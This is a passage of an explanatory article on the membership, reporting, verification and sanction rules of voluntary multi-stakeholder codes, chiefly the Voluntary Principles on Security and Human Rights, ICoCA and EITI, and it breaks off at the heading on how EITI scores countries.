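# Participation and verification criteria in voluntary multi-stakeholder codes of conduct

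## What voluntary multi-stakeholder codes are and what their criteria are for

A voluntary multi-stakeholder code of conduct is a set of standards for companies that no court enforces and that companies and civil society groups govern together, often with governments. The civil society groups are mostly non-governmental organisations (NGOs) that work on human rights or the environment, and sometimes trade unions. Such codes exist for timber, palm oil, clothing, mining, private security and internet companies. *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020), by MSI Integrity, a research group that began at Harvard Law School, covers 40 of them. Companies that build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) have since signed safety commitments that partly resemble these codes.

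Each code on MSI Integrity's list has a governing body on which several groups sit, standards that apply across borders and bear on human rights, and some way of assuring outsiders that members comply. Of the codes that disclose who sits on their main decision-making body, 98% seat both companies and civil society groups, 40% seat governments, and only 13% seat people from the populations the standards are meant to protect. In codes that count votes by group, each group, such as companies, governments or NGOs, is called a pillar.

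A code's participation criteria are the conditions for joining it and staying in it. A member belongs to a body with rules and votes, whereas a signatory has only endorsed a text. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for checks against standards, makes a related distinction between a member, who takes part in developing, revising or approving the rules, and a participant, who works under the rules without helping to write them.

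### Why the codes arose

Governments first tried to write international rules for multinational companies, but produced little that was binding. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted guidelines in 1976, and the International Labour Organization adopted a declaration in 1977. Utting notes in *Regulating Business via Multistakeholder Initiatives* that neither binds states or companies. Long negotiations over a UN code for transnational companies failed in the early 1990s.

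By then economic liberalisation had popularised the idea that companies could regulate themselves. An OECD inventory found 246 codes of conduct, 83% of them from single companies or from industry and trade associations. Many left out labour rights, bribery or tax. Utting, writing in late 2001, reports that suppliers displayed codes in languages their workers could not read, that workers did not know where to take a complaint, and that some brands left suppliers with thin margins to pay for compliance. One of the loudest criticisms was that the codes lacked any independent check. Shell and some other companies later acknowledged that "trust me" had been an ineffective answer, and sceptics began to demand "show me" or "prove it".

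John Ruggie, the UN Special Representative for business and human rights, reviewed 65 recent NGO allegations against companies in his *Interim report of the Special Representative of the Secretary-General* (UN Commission on Human Rights, 2006). Oil, gas and mining accounted for two thirds of the allegations and most of the gravest ones, which typically involved acts by public or private security forces guarding company property, large-scale corruption, labour abuses, and harm to local and indigenous communities. The cases occurred in 27 countries. Nearly two thirds of those countries were in conflict or had recently come out of it, and 25 fell below the world average on the World Bank's rule-of-law index. Ruggie cautioned that NGOs probably pick out the most egregious cases, so the sample reflects the worst situations rather than business abroad in general. In a poor district without working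 public institutions, a responsible mining company may have to perform government functions for which it is ill equipped, while a less responsible one can exploit the absence of those institutions.

Such host governments could not police the companies, and the companies' home governments seemed unlikely to do so. Freeman, in *The Voluntary Principles at 20*, recalls that he saw little chance of binding rules when he led the American side in drafting that code for oil and mining companies in 2000. The code was instead a bargain in which the NGOs accepted that companies needed security forces to protect their sites and staff, and the companies accepted human rights safeguards on how they used those forces. Three years later, a UN expert body approved draft "Norms" for companies, written in treaty-like language. Most of business opposed them, many human rights groups supported them, and in 2004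 the UN Commission on Human Rights said the draft had no legal standing. Abbott and Snidal (2010), in *Strengthening International Regulation Through Transnational New Governance*, see the whole wave of voluntary standards as a response to the failure of treaties and intergovernmental bodies to regulate international business.

Companies had mixed reasons for taking part. Vogel (2006), in *The Private Regulation of Global Corporate Conduct*, observes that some codes fill gaps in public regulation, some have strengthened it, and others were created to avoid more of it. Abbott and Snidal add that some firms adopted largely symbolic codes of their own to avoid regulation, and that critics exposed several as shams. A company with this motive wants the reputation a code brings while changing its conduct as little as possible. Whether it can do this depends on the participation criteria and how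 they are checked.

### Laws, company policies and trade association codes

A multi-stakeholder code differs from its neighbours mainly in who writes the rules and who decides that a company has broken them.

| Instrument | Who writes the rules | Who judges a breach | What a breach can cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | A legislature or regulator | Courts and public agencies | Fines, damages, loss of a licence |
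| Company policy | The company | The company | Whatever the company decides, plus bad publicity |
| Trade association's code | Companies in the same industry | The association | A rebuke or expulsion by fellow companies |
| Multi-stakeholder code | Companies and NGOs, often with governments | A body on which each group sits, sometimes with an outside checker | A corrective plan, suspension, expulsion or public naming |

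According to Vogel, violators of voluntary codes face social or market penalties instead of legal ones. But the codes are not entirely separate from law. They typically commit companies to obey the host country's law, and Ruggie told the UN Commission on Human Rights about a company that had written the text of a voluntary code into its agreements with host governments, which may have made the code enforceable. Law is also not always more effective than voluntary regulation. Vogel judges that voluntary regulation of global companies has had about as much effect as many international treaties.

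NGO seats should distinguish a multi-stakeholder code from a trade association's. MSI Integrity agrees that such codes owe their perceived legitimacy to the presence of groups that might act as watchdogs, but argues that these groups are weak in practice. They have less money and staff than the companies, they disagree among themselves, and they usually need company votes to pass a reform. If that is right, a code can appear jointly governed while the companies keep control of every decision that would require them to give something up.

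### The five parts of a code

However long its rulebook, a code comes apart into five parts.

- Entry conditions are what an applicant has to do or show before it joins. They range from signing a text to passing an outside assessment or winning the votes of existing members.
- Continuing duties are what a member has to do to remain one, such as assessing risks at its sites, training guards, attending meetings or paying dues.
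- Reporting covers what members disclose, and to whom. A self-report is a member's own account of how it has carried out the code. Some self-reports are public. Others go only to fellow members, who may get a franker account that way, while outsiders get none.
- Verification is the checking of those accounts, or of the conduct behind them.
- Sanctions are the measures open to the code's governing body when a member is in breach: a corrective plan, suspension, expulsion or public naming.

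Most codes on MSI Integrity's list also have a grievance mechanism, a procedure through which people harmed by a member can complain and seek a remedy. Complaints can inform both verification and sanctions, since people who live beside a mine, for example, may know things that a visiting auditor misses. Utting emphasized complaints because regular monitoring of thousands of workplaces is complex, expensive and hard to extend.

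A weakness in one part can make another ineffective. A governing body cannot use its power to expel if nobody detects breaches, and a strict entry test is poor evidence of a company's current conduct if the company passed it ten years ago and has not been checked since. The most common worry is decoupling, in which a company adopts a policy on paper without changing its practice. Reporting requirements that cover only policies and training hours will not reveal decoupling.

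### Who does the checking

Standards bodies classify checks by the checker's relation to the thing being checked. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong gives the example of a toy that may contain heavy metals. If the manufacturer tests the toy, that is a first-party check. If a shop that wants to buy the toy tests it, that is a second-party check, because the shop has an interest as a user. If a laboratory that neither of them owns tests a sample, that is a third-party check.

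Whether a check counts as first-party or third-party depends on who controls the checker. Under the ISO/IEC definitions, an outside consultant who acts for the manufacturer and under its control still performs a first-party check. ISO/IEC defines independence as freedom from another's control or authority and does not mention fees, so a laboratory can apparently count as a third party even if the manufacturer pays it. Impartiality, which means freedom from bias or conflicts of interest, is a separate requirement, so a checker can be independent without being impartial.

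Peer review, in which other members of a code examine one member's conduct, does not fit this scheme neatly. The member under review does not control the reviewers, but they share an interest in the code's reputation, and each can expect to be reviewed in turn.

Third-party verification of a company's conduct is a check against stated criteria by someone who is neither the company nor another member of the code. The criteria matter as much as the checker. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards agency, gives the example of a coffee pot, where a standard for the cord gives no assurance about the heating element, however competent the tester. Similarly, if a security code's auditors look only at training records, their audit gives no assurance about the company's other security practices. ISO/IEC reserves "verification" for confirming that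 claims are true, such as claims about events that have already occurred. For a claim about intended future use, a checker can confirm only that it is plausible, which ISO/IEC calls "validation". A company's promise about its conduct next year therefore cannot be verified until the year is over.

### When membership is credible and when it is merely reputational

A code is credible if knowing that a company is a member lets outsiders learn something true about its conduct that they could not have learned otherwise. It is merely reputational if members gain standing regardless of their conduct.

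In a hypothetical region, half the mining companies treat nearby communities well, half treat them badly, and the public record doesn't show which are which. If 80% of the well-behaved companies and 20% of the badly behaved ones belong to a code, then 80% of its members behave well. An outsider who learns that a company is a member can therefore raise the estimated chance that it behaves well from 50% to 80%. If 60% of each group belong, half the members behave well and the outsider learns nothing from membership. A code is credible if P(G | M, I) > P(G | I), where G is good conduct, M is membership and I is everything already public. Because I includes reputation, a code that admits only companies already famous for good conduct adds no information, even if every member deserves its place.

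The numbers can also run the other way. Free riding means taking the reputation that a code confers without bearing the cost of complying, and the companies with most to gain from it are those whose reputation most needs repair. If they join in large numbers while better companies see no reason to bother, the result is adverse selection: a code with weak checks attracts the firms with the worst conduct, and membership becomes a bad sign that the public reads as a good one. (Utting uses "free rider" for the companies that never join at all. Ruggie, too, warned that "determined laggards", whom he considered the biggest problem, tend to stay outside.)

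Credibility in this sense is different from effect. A code might be credible without changing anyone's conduct, because its entry conditions keep bad companies out. If a code improves every member a little but companies outside it improve as much, outsiders learn almost nothing from membership. The best-known dispute about these codes is partly about effect and partly about credibility. MSI Integrity asked whether the codes protect people from abuse, hold companies to account and give victims a remedy, and concluded that the experiment had failed. Freeman calls that verdict unreasonable, because the founders meant the codes to supplement governments, not replace them. A code could leave most victims without a remedy, as MSI Integrity says, and still separate careful companies from careless ones. MSI Integrity also makes a narrower charge that directly concerns credibility, which is that codes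 that set standards without adequate checks risk giving members "powerful reputational benefits" while abuses persist.

If a code is credible, it should reject some applicants or require them to change before joining. Members should do better than similar non-members on measures that the members do not themselves supply, such as injuries, court findings or complaints from local people. Reports should contain some bad news. Members that stop complying should lose their membership, and some companies should leave when the criteria become stricter. If a code only improves its members' reputations, nearly every applicant gets in and nearly every member stays. Members adopt more policies but outcomes stay the same, and public approval rises when a company joins, regardless of what it does afterwards. A code that has never expelled anyone may have excellent members or a governing body that never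 checks compliance, so the absence of expulsions is evidence for either explanation only if we know how thoroughly compliance was checked.

Rulebooks are the easiest evidence to get. They show what a code requires and what its governing body could do in a bad case, and therefore the most that membership could prove. They don't show whether anyone applies the rules. Researchers can use theory to work out which criteria a badly behaved company would find too costly to meet, if the assumptions about costs and detection hold.

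Statistical comparisons of members with non-members come closer to measuring conduct, but the two groups differ in more than membership. Freeman infers that the Voluntary Principles have saved lives, partly because fatal incidents since 2012 appear to have involved almost only smaller companies outside the code. He calls the evidence circumstantial and anecdotal. Larger companies have more staff, more money and more journalists watching them, and might have had fewer deaths even without a code. A good comparison has to match companies on these differences and follow them from before they joined.

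Experiments avoid the problem by assigting the treatment at random, for instance by changing how auditors are assigned and paid, or by showing a label to some members of the public and not to others. They can isolate a cause, but usually only for one step in the causal chain and in one setting. Case histories of complaints, expulsions and walkouts show what a governing body did when enforcement had drawbacks. They over-represent scandals because breaches that nobody noticed are not recorded.

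The codes themselves have published less evidence of their effects than one might expect given their age. *The effectiveness of multi-stakeholder initiatives in the oil and gas sector* (Morrison and Wilde, 2007) concluded that three codes had yet to show clearly that they made a difference to the people living near company operations. Thirteen years later, MSI Integrity found that only five of the 20 oldest codes on its list had directly measured their effect on such people in the previous five years. Several counted audited factories or participating countries instead, figures that would not distinguish a credible code from a merely reputational one.

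## The membership rules of the Voluntary Principles on Security and Human Rights

The Voluntary Principles, the code for oil and mining companies that Freeman helped to draft in 2000, cover three subjects. A company should assess the risk of violence around its sites, taking into account the human rights records of local security forces. It should use its influence so that the police and soldiers who protect a site use force only when strictly necessary. It should also vet, train and monitor its private guards. The membership rules are in separate documents.

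The Voluntary Principles Initiative, which runs the code, had over 75 members and observers by April 2026, according to its *Activities Report 2025/26* (2026). Its *How we are governed and operate* lists 33 companies and ten governments, with NGOs as the third category of member. Observers, such as the International Committee of the Red Cross, attend some meetings. All full members vote in a yearly plenary, and a Board (formerly the Steering Committee) of four governments, four companies and four NGOs runs the organisation between plenaries.

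The initiative is restructuring. At the end of 2024 its Board approved a move from the Netherlands to the United States, which allows it to merge with the separate Dutch association that held its money. The initiative has also hired an Executive Director and is replacing a contracted secretariat with its own staff. The stated aims are lower costs and more continuity. The newest membership documents leave some matters, including the majority needed to remove a member, to the bylaws.

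### From one condition to ten duties

According to the business association BSR (2006), a company or NGO could at first join the plenary only if its home government already belonged. No other early condition is known, and the members dropped this one in May 2006. Applicants now had to promise to act in good faith, promote and implement the principles, share experiences and report publicly at least once a year. The existing members had to agree to each admission by consensus. The initiative then had 16 companies, four governments and seven NGOs, including Amnesty International and Oxfam, which later left.

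The plenary adopted formal criteria in Washington in 2007. The Voluntary Principles Initiative's *Participation Criteria* sets out seven duties: promote the principles publicly, implement them, attend the plenary, communicate publicly on implementation each year, send the other members an annual report, take part in dialogue, and answer reasonable requests for information. The criteria also created a dispute procedure, open only to members, that could end in expulsion. Under a later edition, members also accept that nobody may use an alleged breach of the code to support a legal claim against a member.

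Later changes added more review by fellow members. In 2015 the plenary required every member to give the others a presentation on its implementation, and in 2019 the initiative created a trial category for companies, called "Engaged". By May 2024 the Voluntary Principles Initiative's *Governance Rules* (2024) ran to more than 80 pages. The initiative's current *Membership Obligations*, dated December 2025, list ten duties for full members. Three of these, the presentation, annual fees and cooperation with any compliance review, were not on the 2007 list.

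The presentation's name has also changed from "verification presentation" to "implementation review presentation". The new name is more accurate because the reviewers hear a company's claims but do not have to confirm them.

Ten of the 33 companies on the current list, including BP, Chevron, ExxonMobil, Rio Tinto and Shell, were already members in May 2006. They joined before the initiative had formal criteria or a trial stage, so their admission is weak evidence about their conduct today. Any assurance that membership gives about their conduct depends almost entirely on the continuing duties.

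### How a company joins

Companies that extract or develop natural resources can apply. These now include renewable energy and large-scale agriculture companies as well as mining, oil and gas companies. The Voluntary Principles Initiative's *Categories of Membership* lists two application deadlines a year, 31 March and 15 September, and there is no application fee. Private security firms cannot join because they do not extract or develop natural resources. The initiative refers them to the International Code of Conduct Association, which has a code for their industry.

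Under the Voluntary Principles Initiative's 2024 rules, an applicant describes its security operations, any agreements with the police or army, its policies and complaints procedures, and how it has responded to past problems. It also names its directors and, if it is privately owned, its larger shareholders, and discloses links to public officials. The Board compares this account with public information and consults the members. But the entry criteria are promises to implement the code and respect human rights, so a company with a poor record can get in if the Board believes it will improve. This is defensible, since a code that admitted only companies with excellent records would have little to improve, but it means that the main test of a company's conduct has to come after it joins.

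A successful applicant becomes an Engaged member, with access to most meetings but no vote. The Voluntary Principles Initiative's *Engaged Corporate Membership Process*, which the Board approved in December 2025, allows two to five years from admission to seek full membership. The 2024 rules had a shorter period, spanning one or two annual plenaries, with a possible extension of up to 12 months.

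1. Normally within the first year, the company gives a presentation of up to two hours on its operations, policies and problems. All members and observers may attend. Two members, at least one of them from another pillar, review the presentation and ask questions.
2. The secretariat turns the members' recommendations into an implementation plan, which the Board normally approves within 30 to 60 days of the presentation.
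3. The company usually has 9 to 12 months to carry out each item, with a check-in after six months.
4. The company submits a written report and answers the members' questions by videoconference.
5. The company asks for full membership, and the Board takes a month to review the request and then votes.

To pass, a company must have made "reasonable progress" on its plan. The written report template suggests at least 300 or 500 words on each of five topics, such as risk assessment and relations with public security forces, and includes questions about gaps. Questions about third-party assessments apply only if the company has had one or plans to have one. The company may invite the Board to visit a site. The 2024 rules also allowed the Steering Committee to do its own fact-gathering before a company became a full member, but the December 2025 process mentions only the invitation.

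The public record allows only a rough check of how many Engaged companies fail to become full members. FIDH's *The Voluntary Principles on Security and Human Rights*, a guide by an international federation of human rights groups, lists five companies that were Engaged in April 2021. Four of them (Dinant, Eni, Gemfields and MMG) are now full members. The fifth, Yara, is no longer on the list, which doesn't show whether it withdrew or the members turned it down. Five companies are too few to support a firm conclusion, and a high pass rate could mean that the companies improved. But the 2024 rules do lean towards admission, since members are to make "every effort" to help a company that falls short, with the goal that it will ultimately pass.

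Membership fees do little to screen applicants by conduct either, because a large mining company can easily afford them. According to the Voluntary Principles Initiative's *VPI Membership Fees* (2025), a company with 3,000 or more employees pays $30,000 a year and one with fewer than ten pays $1,500. Engaged companies pay half and NGOs pay nothing.

### Annual reports and reviews by other members

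A corporate member must implement the principles "throughout their operations", which the Voluntary Principles Initiative defines by three minimum requirements. Company policies must agree with the principles. Every assessment of security risks at a site must include risks to human rights. Where the risk of violations is more than insignificant, the company must take effective and proportionate measures. This third requirement concerns conduct on site and is the hardest to check from a head office.

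Each full member sends the secretariat a report by 30 April. The reporting guidelines in the Voluntary Principles Initiative's 2024 rules ask mainly for procedures: how the company assesses risk, vets guards, and records and investigates incidents. The company chooses which countries to cover. Optional notes suggest that it consider including outcomes, subject to safety, legal, political and other concerns. A company could therefore fully describe its procedure for recording shootings without reporting how many occurred, and such a report would not reveal decoupling between procedure and practice. Under the guidelines, the reports are not meant for grading members against each other.

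The implementation review should reveal some of the information missing from the reports. Under the 2024 rules, each company presents at least once every three years. In a session of 45 to 60 minutes, the company speaks for 15 to 20 minutes, then responds to two volunteer reviewers for 10 to 15, leaving up to half an hour for other questions. The reviewers receive the slides at least seven days ahead. The company chooses the topic, which may be a single site, and need not adopt the secretariat's suggestions for improving the presentation. Afterwards, the company has 14 days to answer any written questions.

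The rules call these sessions an accountability mechanism "at the core", but the company under review supplies nearly all the evidence. An NGO with staff near the mine could bring its own evidence and ask hard questions, but a reviewer who has never been there can judge only whether the company's account is consistent. NGO members may also receive funds from the companies they review. They must disclose this income to the Steering Committee every year, and members with a conflict of interest are supposed to stand aside from the relevant decisions.

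The "verification frameworks" mentioned in several of these documents are each pillar's guidance on how its members should show that they implement the code, which is weaker than the term suggests. The 2024 rules mention the corporate framework only in footnotes, one of which ties the framework's mandatory content to the reporting guideline on local facilities. Under that guideline, a company describes the indicators it uses to assess its own sites. The sites should form a reasonably representative sample, including some problem locations, and the company may include the results where appropriate.

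In standards bodies' terms, verification under the Voluntary Principles is a first-party check followed by peer review. No rule requires a company to accept an outside auditor, before or after admission. The principles call only for guards' practices to be capable of being monitored by companies "or, where appropriate, by independent third parties". Observers hear some presentations under confidentiality, but they have no mandate to test the claims made. The 2024 guidelines also ask governments and NGOs, but not companies, to report on the points raised in their own peer reviews.

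### What happens when a member may be in breach

The Voluntary Principles Initiative's *Compliance Review Process*, which the Board approved in December 2024, begins when an allegation reaches the Board, for example through a member or the secretariat. It can concern a failure to implement the principles, an administrative failure such as unpaid fees, or conduct that might bring the initiative into disrepute. A merger or acquisition that raises questions can also start the process. The wording does not exclude allegations from villagers or journalists, but it does not give them a right to a decision. The Board acts only if it finds the matter credible and significant enough.

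If it does, it starts a "multistakeholder dialogue", in which it gathers information from whomever it thinks appropriate. The dialogue may include several pillars, or it may be a single meeting between the Board and the accused company. The Board then decides whether the matter needs further investigation, and whether the allegation, if corroborated, would meet one of five thresholds for termination:

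- serious or sustained unwillingness or inability to implement the principles in good faith;
- sustained neglect of administrative duties, such as fees, annual reports and implementation reviews;
- knowingly giving the initiative false information;
- significant or sustained disregard of efforts to resolve a material breach through dialogue;
- conduct likely to bring the initiative into disrepute, whether or not it has anything to do with the principles.

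If an alleged breach meets none of these thresholds, the Board investigates further and can impose a corrective plan with a deadline. The matter is closed if the company completes the plan. Otherwise, the failure counts as a new alleged breach and the process begins again, possibly on a faster schedule. If the alleged breach meets a threshold, the Board investigates and may either recommend termination to the plenary, with a high-level description of the reasons, or choose a corrective plan. One fatal shooting by guards would not necessarily meet the first threshold, which concerns the company's willingness and ability to implement the principles.

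Since 1 January 2026, every company and NGO member has also had to offer a complaints process to people whose rights its activities may affect. Governments have to publicise other routes, such as the OECD's National Contact Points, which are government offices that mediate complaints against companies. Previously, the initiative did not guarantee any complaints procedure to people living near a site. But complaints go to the company, and under this process people cannot appeal its decision to the Board.

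The Board approved this process only seven months after the plenary's 2024 rules, which had a more detailed ladder of sanctions.

| Matter | Governance Rules, May 2024 | Compliance Review Process, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to remedy a breach | Generally 6 to 24 months | A deadline in each corrective plan |
| Suspension | "Inactive" status, with no vote and no place at meetings | Not mentioned |
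| Expulsion | By the plenary, after two years of inactive status or directly after a dispute | By the plenary, on the Board's recommendation, with no waiting period |
| Complainant's route to the plenary | Open to a member whatever the outcome of consultations | Not mentioned |
| Return after expulsion | New application possible after 12 months | Not mentioned |

The plenary's final say over expulsion is the only one of these rules that clearly remains in force. Neither the new process nor the Membership Obligations includes the 6-to-24-month range, inactive status, the two-year wait or the right to reapply after 12 months, so these have lapsed unless the bylaws preserve them.

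The new process is stricter in that the Board can recommend termination as soon as it has investigated. Previously, a company could take two years to remedy a breach and spend two more as an inactive member before the Steering Committee recommended expulsion. In other respects the process is looser, since cases have no time limits and can go through the corrective steps more than once. An NGO that disagreed with the Steering Committee could previously put its case to the plenary if the committee had first referred the dispute for consultations. The new process does not include this right, which gives the Board more control over what the other members hear.

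The final vote may also make expulsion difficult. FIDH describes an older rule that required consensus among all members except the complainant and the accused. Under the 2024 rules, if consensus failed, expulsion required the agreement of at least 75% of the members voting in each pillar. If all 29 current full corporate members voted under that rule, eight of them could block another company's expulsion even if every government and NGO supported it.

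### The argument over confidentiality

Outsiders can see who the members are, which of them are still in a trial period, what they pay and most of the rules. Each member must also communicate publicly every year about how it is implementing the principles, but it chooses what to include. Under the Voluntary Principles Initiative's 2024 rules, the annual reports go on a password-protected website. A company may publish its report, and the public version may differ from the one other members read. The secretariat publishes a yearly summary of good practice, progress and key issues. The summary names no members, and all members approve it before publication.

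Nearly everything else is confidential, including the presentations, the minutes and the compliance files. The duty to keep a compliance review secret never expires, even for those who leave the initiative. The 2024 rules also barred the release of any document mainly about one member's activities without that member's permission, so a company could block publication of the initiative's findings about it.

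Members defend this secrecy by saying that it makes "full and open dialogue" possible. For example, a company may learn that the army unit guarding its pipeline beats villagers. Saying so publicly may endanger its informants and staff, and lose it the cooperation of a government it can't replace. In a confidential meeting, it can describe the problem and ask how others have dealt with similar ones. If it expected its words to be made public, it might present only its training programme.

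FIDH objects that there is no system for evaluating how closely an individual company follows the principles, because only general reports are made public. It also reports that critics call the process opaque. Outsiders can't tell whether discussions are frank or merely polite, or whether a company that admitted a problem in one review had solved it by the next.

The need for candour justifies some secrecy, but less than the rules impose. It is a good reason to withhold the names of witnesses and army units and the details of negotiations with a government. But the initiative could publish the date of a company's last review, whether the company filed its report on time, how many compliance reviews the Board opened last year and how they ended, all without endangering an informant. Speaking candidly in the meetings is also less safe than it looks. Colombia, the Democratic Republic of the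 Congo, Ghana and Mozambique are members, so a company that describes police abuses in one of those countries may have that government in the audience.

### An invented complaint

Suppose a copper company is a full member and the national police guard its mine. The police arrive at a protest in trucks the company lent them and shoot two villagers dead. Under the principles, the company should report credible allegations of abuse by public forces, press for a proper investigation and monitor how the forces use its equipment.

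The families first complain through the company's own grievance mechanism. The company replies that the police are responsible for their own actions. The public learns about this only if the families or a journalist publicise it.

When a local group takes a complaint from families to an NGO that belongs to the initiative, the NGO alerts the Board. If the Board decides that the matter isn't significant enough, the case ends there, and no rule requires the Board to publish its reasons or even disclose that it received a complaint. If the Board opens a dialogue instead, it may invite the NGO to take part. The NGO must sign a confidentiality agreement before it sees any documents and can't show them to the families, and the public still learns nothing from the initiative.

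The Board finds that the company was careless with its trucks but is willing to improve. It decides that no termination threshold applies and sets a nine-month plan, under which the company will sign an agreement with the police on the use of vehicles and log each loan. In its next public statement, the company may refer to a "strengthened vehicle policy" without mentioning the deaths. It stays on the members' list, which does not distinguish it from companies that have never faced a complaint.

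Nine months later the company has done nothing, so the process starts again. The Board now finds a sustained disregard of its efforts and recommends termination. The plenary votes to expel the company, and its name disappears from the website. Its name would also have disappeared if it had resigned the day before the vote, as the 2024 rules allowed any member to do at any time. Equinor, Norsk Hydro and Tullow Oil were on FIDH's list of members in 2021 but are not on the current one, which gives no reason for their absence.

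## Codes with outside checks: private security, resource revenues and internet companies

Members of the Voluntary Principles question each other, but nobody from outside tests their answers. Three other codes add an outside check. The International Code of Conduct Association (ICoCA) oversees private security companies. The Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI) covers what companies pay governments for oil, gas and minerals. The Global Network Initiative (GNI) covers how internet and telecoms companies respond when governments restrict speech or intrude on users' privacy. "Independently checked" means something different in each code because the checkers examine different things.

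### What a security company's certificate attests

Switzerland launched the talks that produced the private security code in 2010, and ICoCA dates from 2013, according to ICoCA's *About Us*. The code sets out what security companies owe people under human rights law and the law of armed conflict. Like the Voluntary Principles, ICoCA has three pillars: companies, governments and civil society groups.

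ICoCA's undated factsheet *For Private Security Companies* describes two levels at which a security company can join. Affiliates have no vote and never have to be certified. Members can vote and must become certified within three years of joining. ICoCA's *Certification* refers to "transitional" membership, which is apparently the period before certification. Companies at both levels pay an application fee and annual dues, assess themselves each year and accept monitoring.

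To obtain ICoCA certification, a company first engages an outside certification body, such as Intertek or MSS Global, to audit it against one of three standards: PSC.1, an American standard for security on land; ISO 18788, its international counterpart; or ISO 28007, for armed guards on ships. ICoCA then conducts its own assessment and background checks. Certification bodies normally hold accreditation for the particular standard. In countries where that is unavailable, ICoCA accepts bodies with a general accreditation to certify management systems if they meet its competency requirements.

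PSC.1 and ISO 18788 are management-system standards, which specify the procedures a company needs, such as those for assessing risks, training guards and investigating incidents. An auditor looks for evidence that the procedures exist and that staff use them, but can see only a sample of the company's work. In its factsheet, ICoCA describes certification as a public statement that a company's "policies and systems" have passed an independent review. On its certification page, ICoCA describes it as third-party verification of how the company implements the code, which sounds closer to a finding about conduct.

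It is safer to read a certificate as a description of a company's system than as a promise about what happens at every site. Suppose a company guards twelve factories, and the auditor visits two and finds trained guards and a well-kept incident log at both. At a third factory, guards beat a trespasser and don't record it. The certificate still describes the company's system accurately. It is good evidence that the company keeps a log, but weak evidence that the log is complete. The gap between procedure and practice at the third factory is an example of decoupling, and a better-written procedure would not reveal it.

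Evidence about conduct in the field comes mostly from ICoCA's own monitoring. ICoCA's *Monitoring* describes planned visits to companies' operations, spot checks in response to complaints or known problems, and continuous tracking of news in several languages. More than 40 civil society organisations also report what they see. These sources are more independent than the self-assessment and the certifier's audit because the company does not control them. A local group may hear about a beating from the victim's family, for example. But coverage presumably depends on where the groups and journalists are, so a lack of reports from a remote district may only mean that no one was monitoring it.

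This monitoring also covers affiliates. Certification therefore mainly adds assurance about systems, since the limited field checks apply to everyone. As a result, an affiliate operating in a capital full of journalists might be watched more closely than a certified member in a remote mining area.

ICoCA also runs a complaints and remediation mechanism, so a person harmed by a guard can take a complaint to someone other than the guard's employer. The Voluntary Principles do not guarantee this option. ICoCA publishes an archive of its Board's minutes, while the Voluntary Principles keep their minutes confidential. ICoCA's factsheet and certification page for companies do not specify a penalty for a member that is still uncertified after three years, and the factsheet is inconsistent about the deadline, using both "should" and "required".

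### Why a security company would bother

ICoCA lists help in winning business as the first benefit of joining. Some buyers of security services ask bidders for ICoCA status or give them credit for it. ICoCA says these buyers include the United States, the United Kingdom, Switzerland, the United Nations, the football federation FIFA and the shipping company Maersk.

Without a buyer's requirement, a company weighs the cost of audits and training against a somewhat better reputation. If a government considers bids only from certified companies, the certificate is worth the profit on every contract that requires it, and a company that loses its certificate can no longer compete for those contracts. The code can remain voluntary in law even though any company that wants that government's business has to comply with it.

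The pressure this puts on companies depends on details that ICoCA's list leaves out. The list groups together buyers that "required or preferred" ICoCA status, and it doesn't separate affiliation, membership and certification. Buyers that accept affiliates get a self-assessment and ICoCA's monitoring, and certification adds an outside audit. A preference may matter little if a competitor offers a lower price. The factsheet is undated and ICoCA has an interest in recruiting, so it is weak evidence of what any of the three governments now requires in its laws or contracts.

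Pressure also comes from large companies that hire guards. According to ICoCA, a growing number of multinationals have joined as observers to improve their checks on security suppliers. ICoCA advises them that using certified companies helps them meet their obligations under the EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, a law on human rights and environmental risks in supply chains. A mining company in the Voluntary Principles already has to vet its private guards and could use the certificate to help do so, but it would still need to check how they behave at its own site.

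Buyers may reward a company's association with ICoCA without checking its level of participation. ICoCA's factsheet describes both members and affiliates as "recognised as industry leaders". An affiliate that never intends to seek certification gets that description for joining, reporting on itself and paying its dues, so it can free ride unless the monitoring is good.

### EITI puts a country to the test

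EITI's founders agreed on its principles in 2003, partly because they believed that public understanding of government revenues would improve public debate. Companies and civil society groups take part, but EITI grades, suspends and removes countries. The current standard dates from 2023, and EITI aims to put a revision to its Board in late 2028.

Before applying to join EITI, a government must publicly declare that it will implement the standard, appoint a senior person to lead the work, and set up a national multi-stakeholder group with representatives of government, companies and civil society (EITI 2023). The group agrees on a work plan with a full budget and endorses the application, which EITI publishes on its website. EITI's international Board aims to decide within eight weeks. A country is admitted on the basis of these preparations and has up to 18 months afterwards to publish its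 first figures. Its first assessment starts within two and a half years of admission.

The national group has power over what the public learns because it decides how large a payment must be to count as "material", meaning that leaving it out could significantly affect the completeness of the figures. A government that controlled the group could keep the threshold high. To prevent such control, each of the three sides appoints its own representatives, and the civil society members must be independent of the government and the companies. The sides need not have equal numbers of seats. Civil society groups must also be able to criticise the process without reprisals, and EITI's assessors consider whether people have censored themselves out of fear.

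#### Comparing two sets of books

In the basic version of EITI reporting, companies disclose what they paid and government agencies disclose what they received, broken down by project, company, agency and type of payment. UK EITI's *EITI Standard explainer* (2024) describes the process in Britain, where an independent reconciliation compares the two sets of figures.

If a mining company reports paying $40 million in royalties and the tax office reports receiving $34 million, someone has to explain the other $6 million. The cause may be a payment the two sides recorded in different years, a clerical error or theft. The comparison is useful because the two sides keep separate books, so an official who diverts money needs the company to misstate its payments too in order to hide it.

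The comparison misses any loss that lowers both figures equally. If a company declares less ore than it shipped, it pays less in royalties, and the company and the government can accurately report the same low sum. The comparison also misses bribes paid for cheap licences. EITI tries to cover some of these cases by requiring countries to publish production and export figures, as well as the contracts and licences they have granted or amended since January 2021. Readers can compare the declared ore with the exports, but this takes some skill, and the company may have falsified both.

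Not every country has to compare company payments with government revenues, because the EITI standard calls for disclosure of payments "and/or" revenues and the national group may agree to disclosure by one side only. The reliability of the figures then depends largely on the ordinary auditing of company and government accounts. The group has to adopt a checking procedure endorsed by EITI's Board or get permission to use another. The figures can also be old, as countries had until the end of 2025 to publish data for 2023.

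The standard's verbs show how strict each rule is. Assessors score a country on what it "must" do. If something is "expected", the national group has to discuss it and record why it did or did not disclose. Anything "encouraged" is optional. For example, countries must publish new contracts but are only encouraged to keep a public register of companies' ultimate owners, even though companies themselves have to disclose those owners.

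#### How EITI arrives at a score

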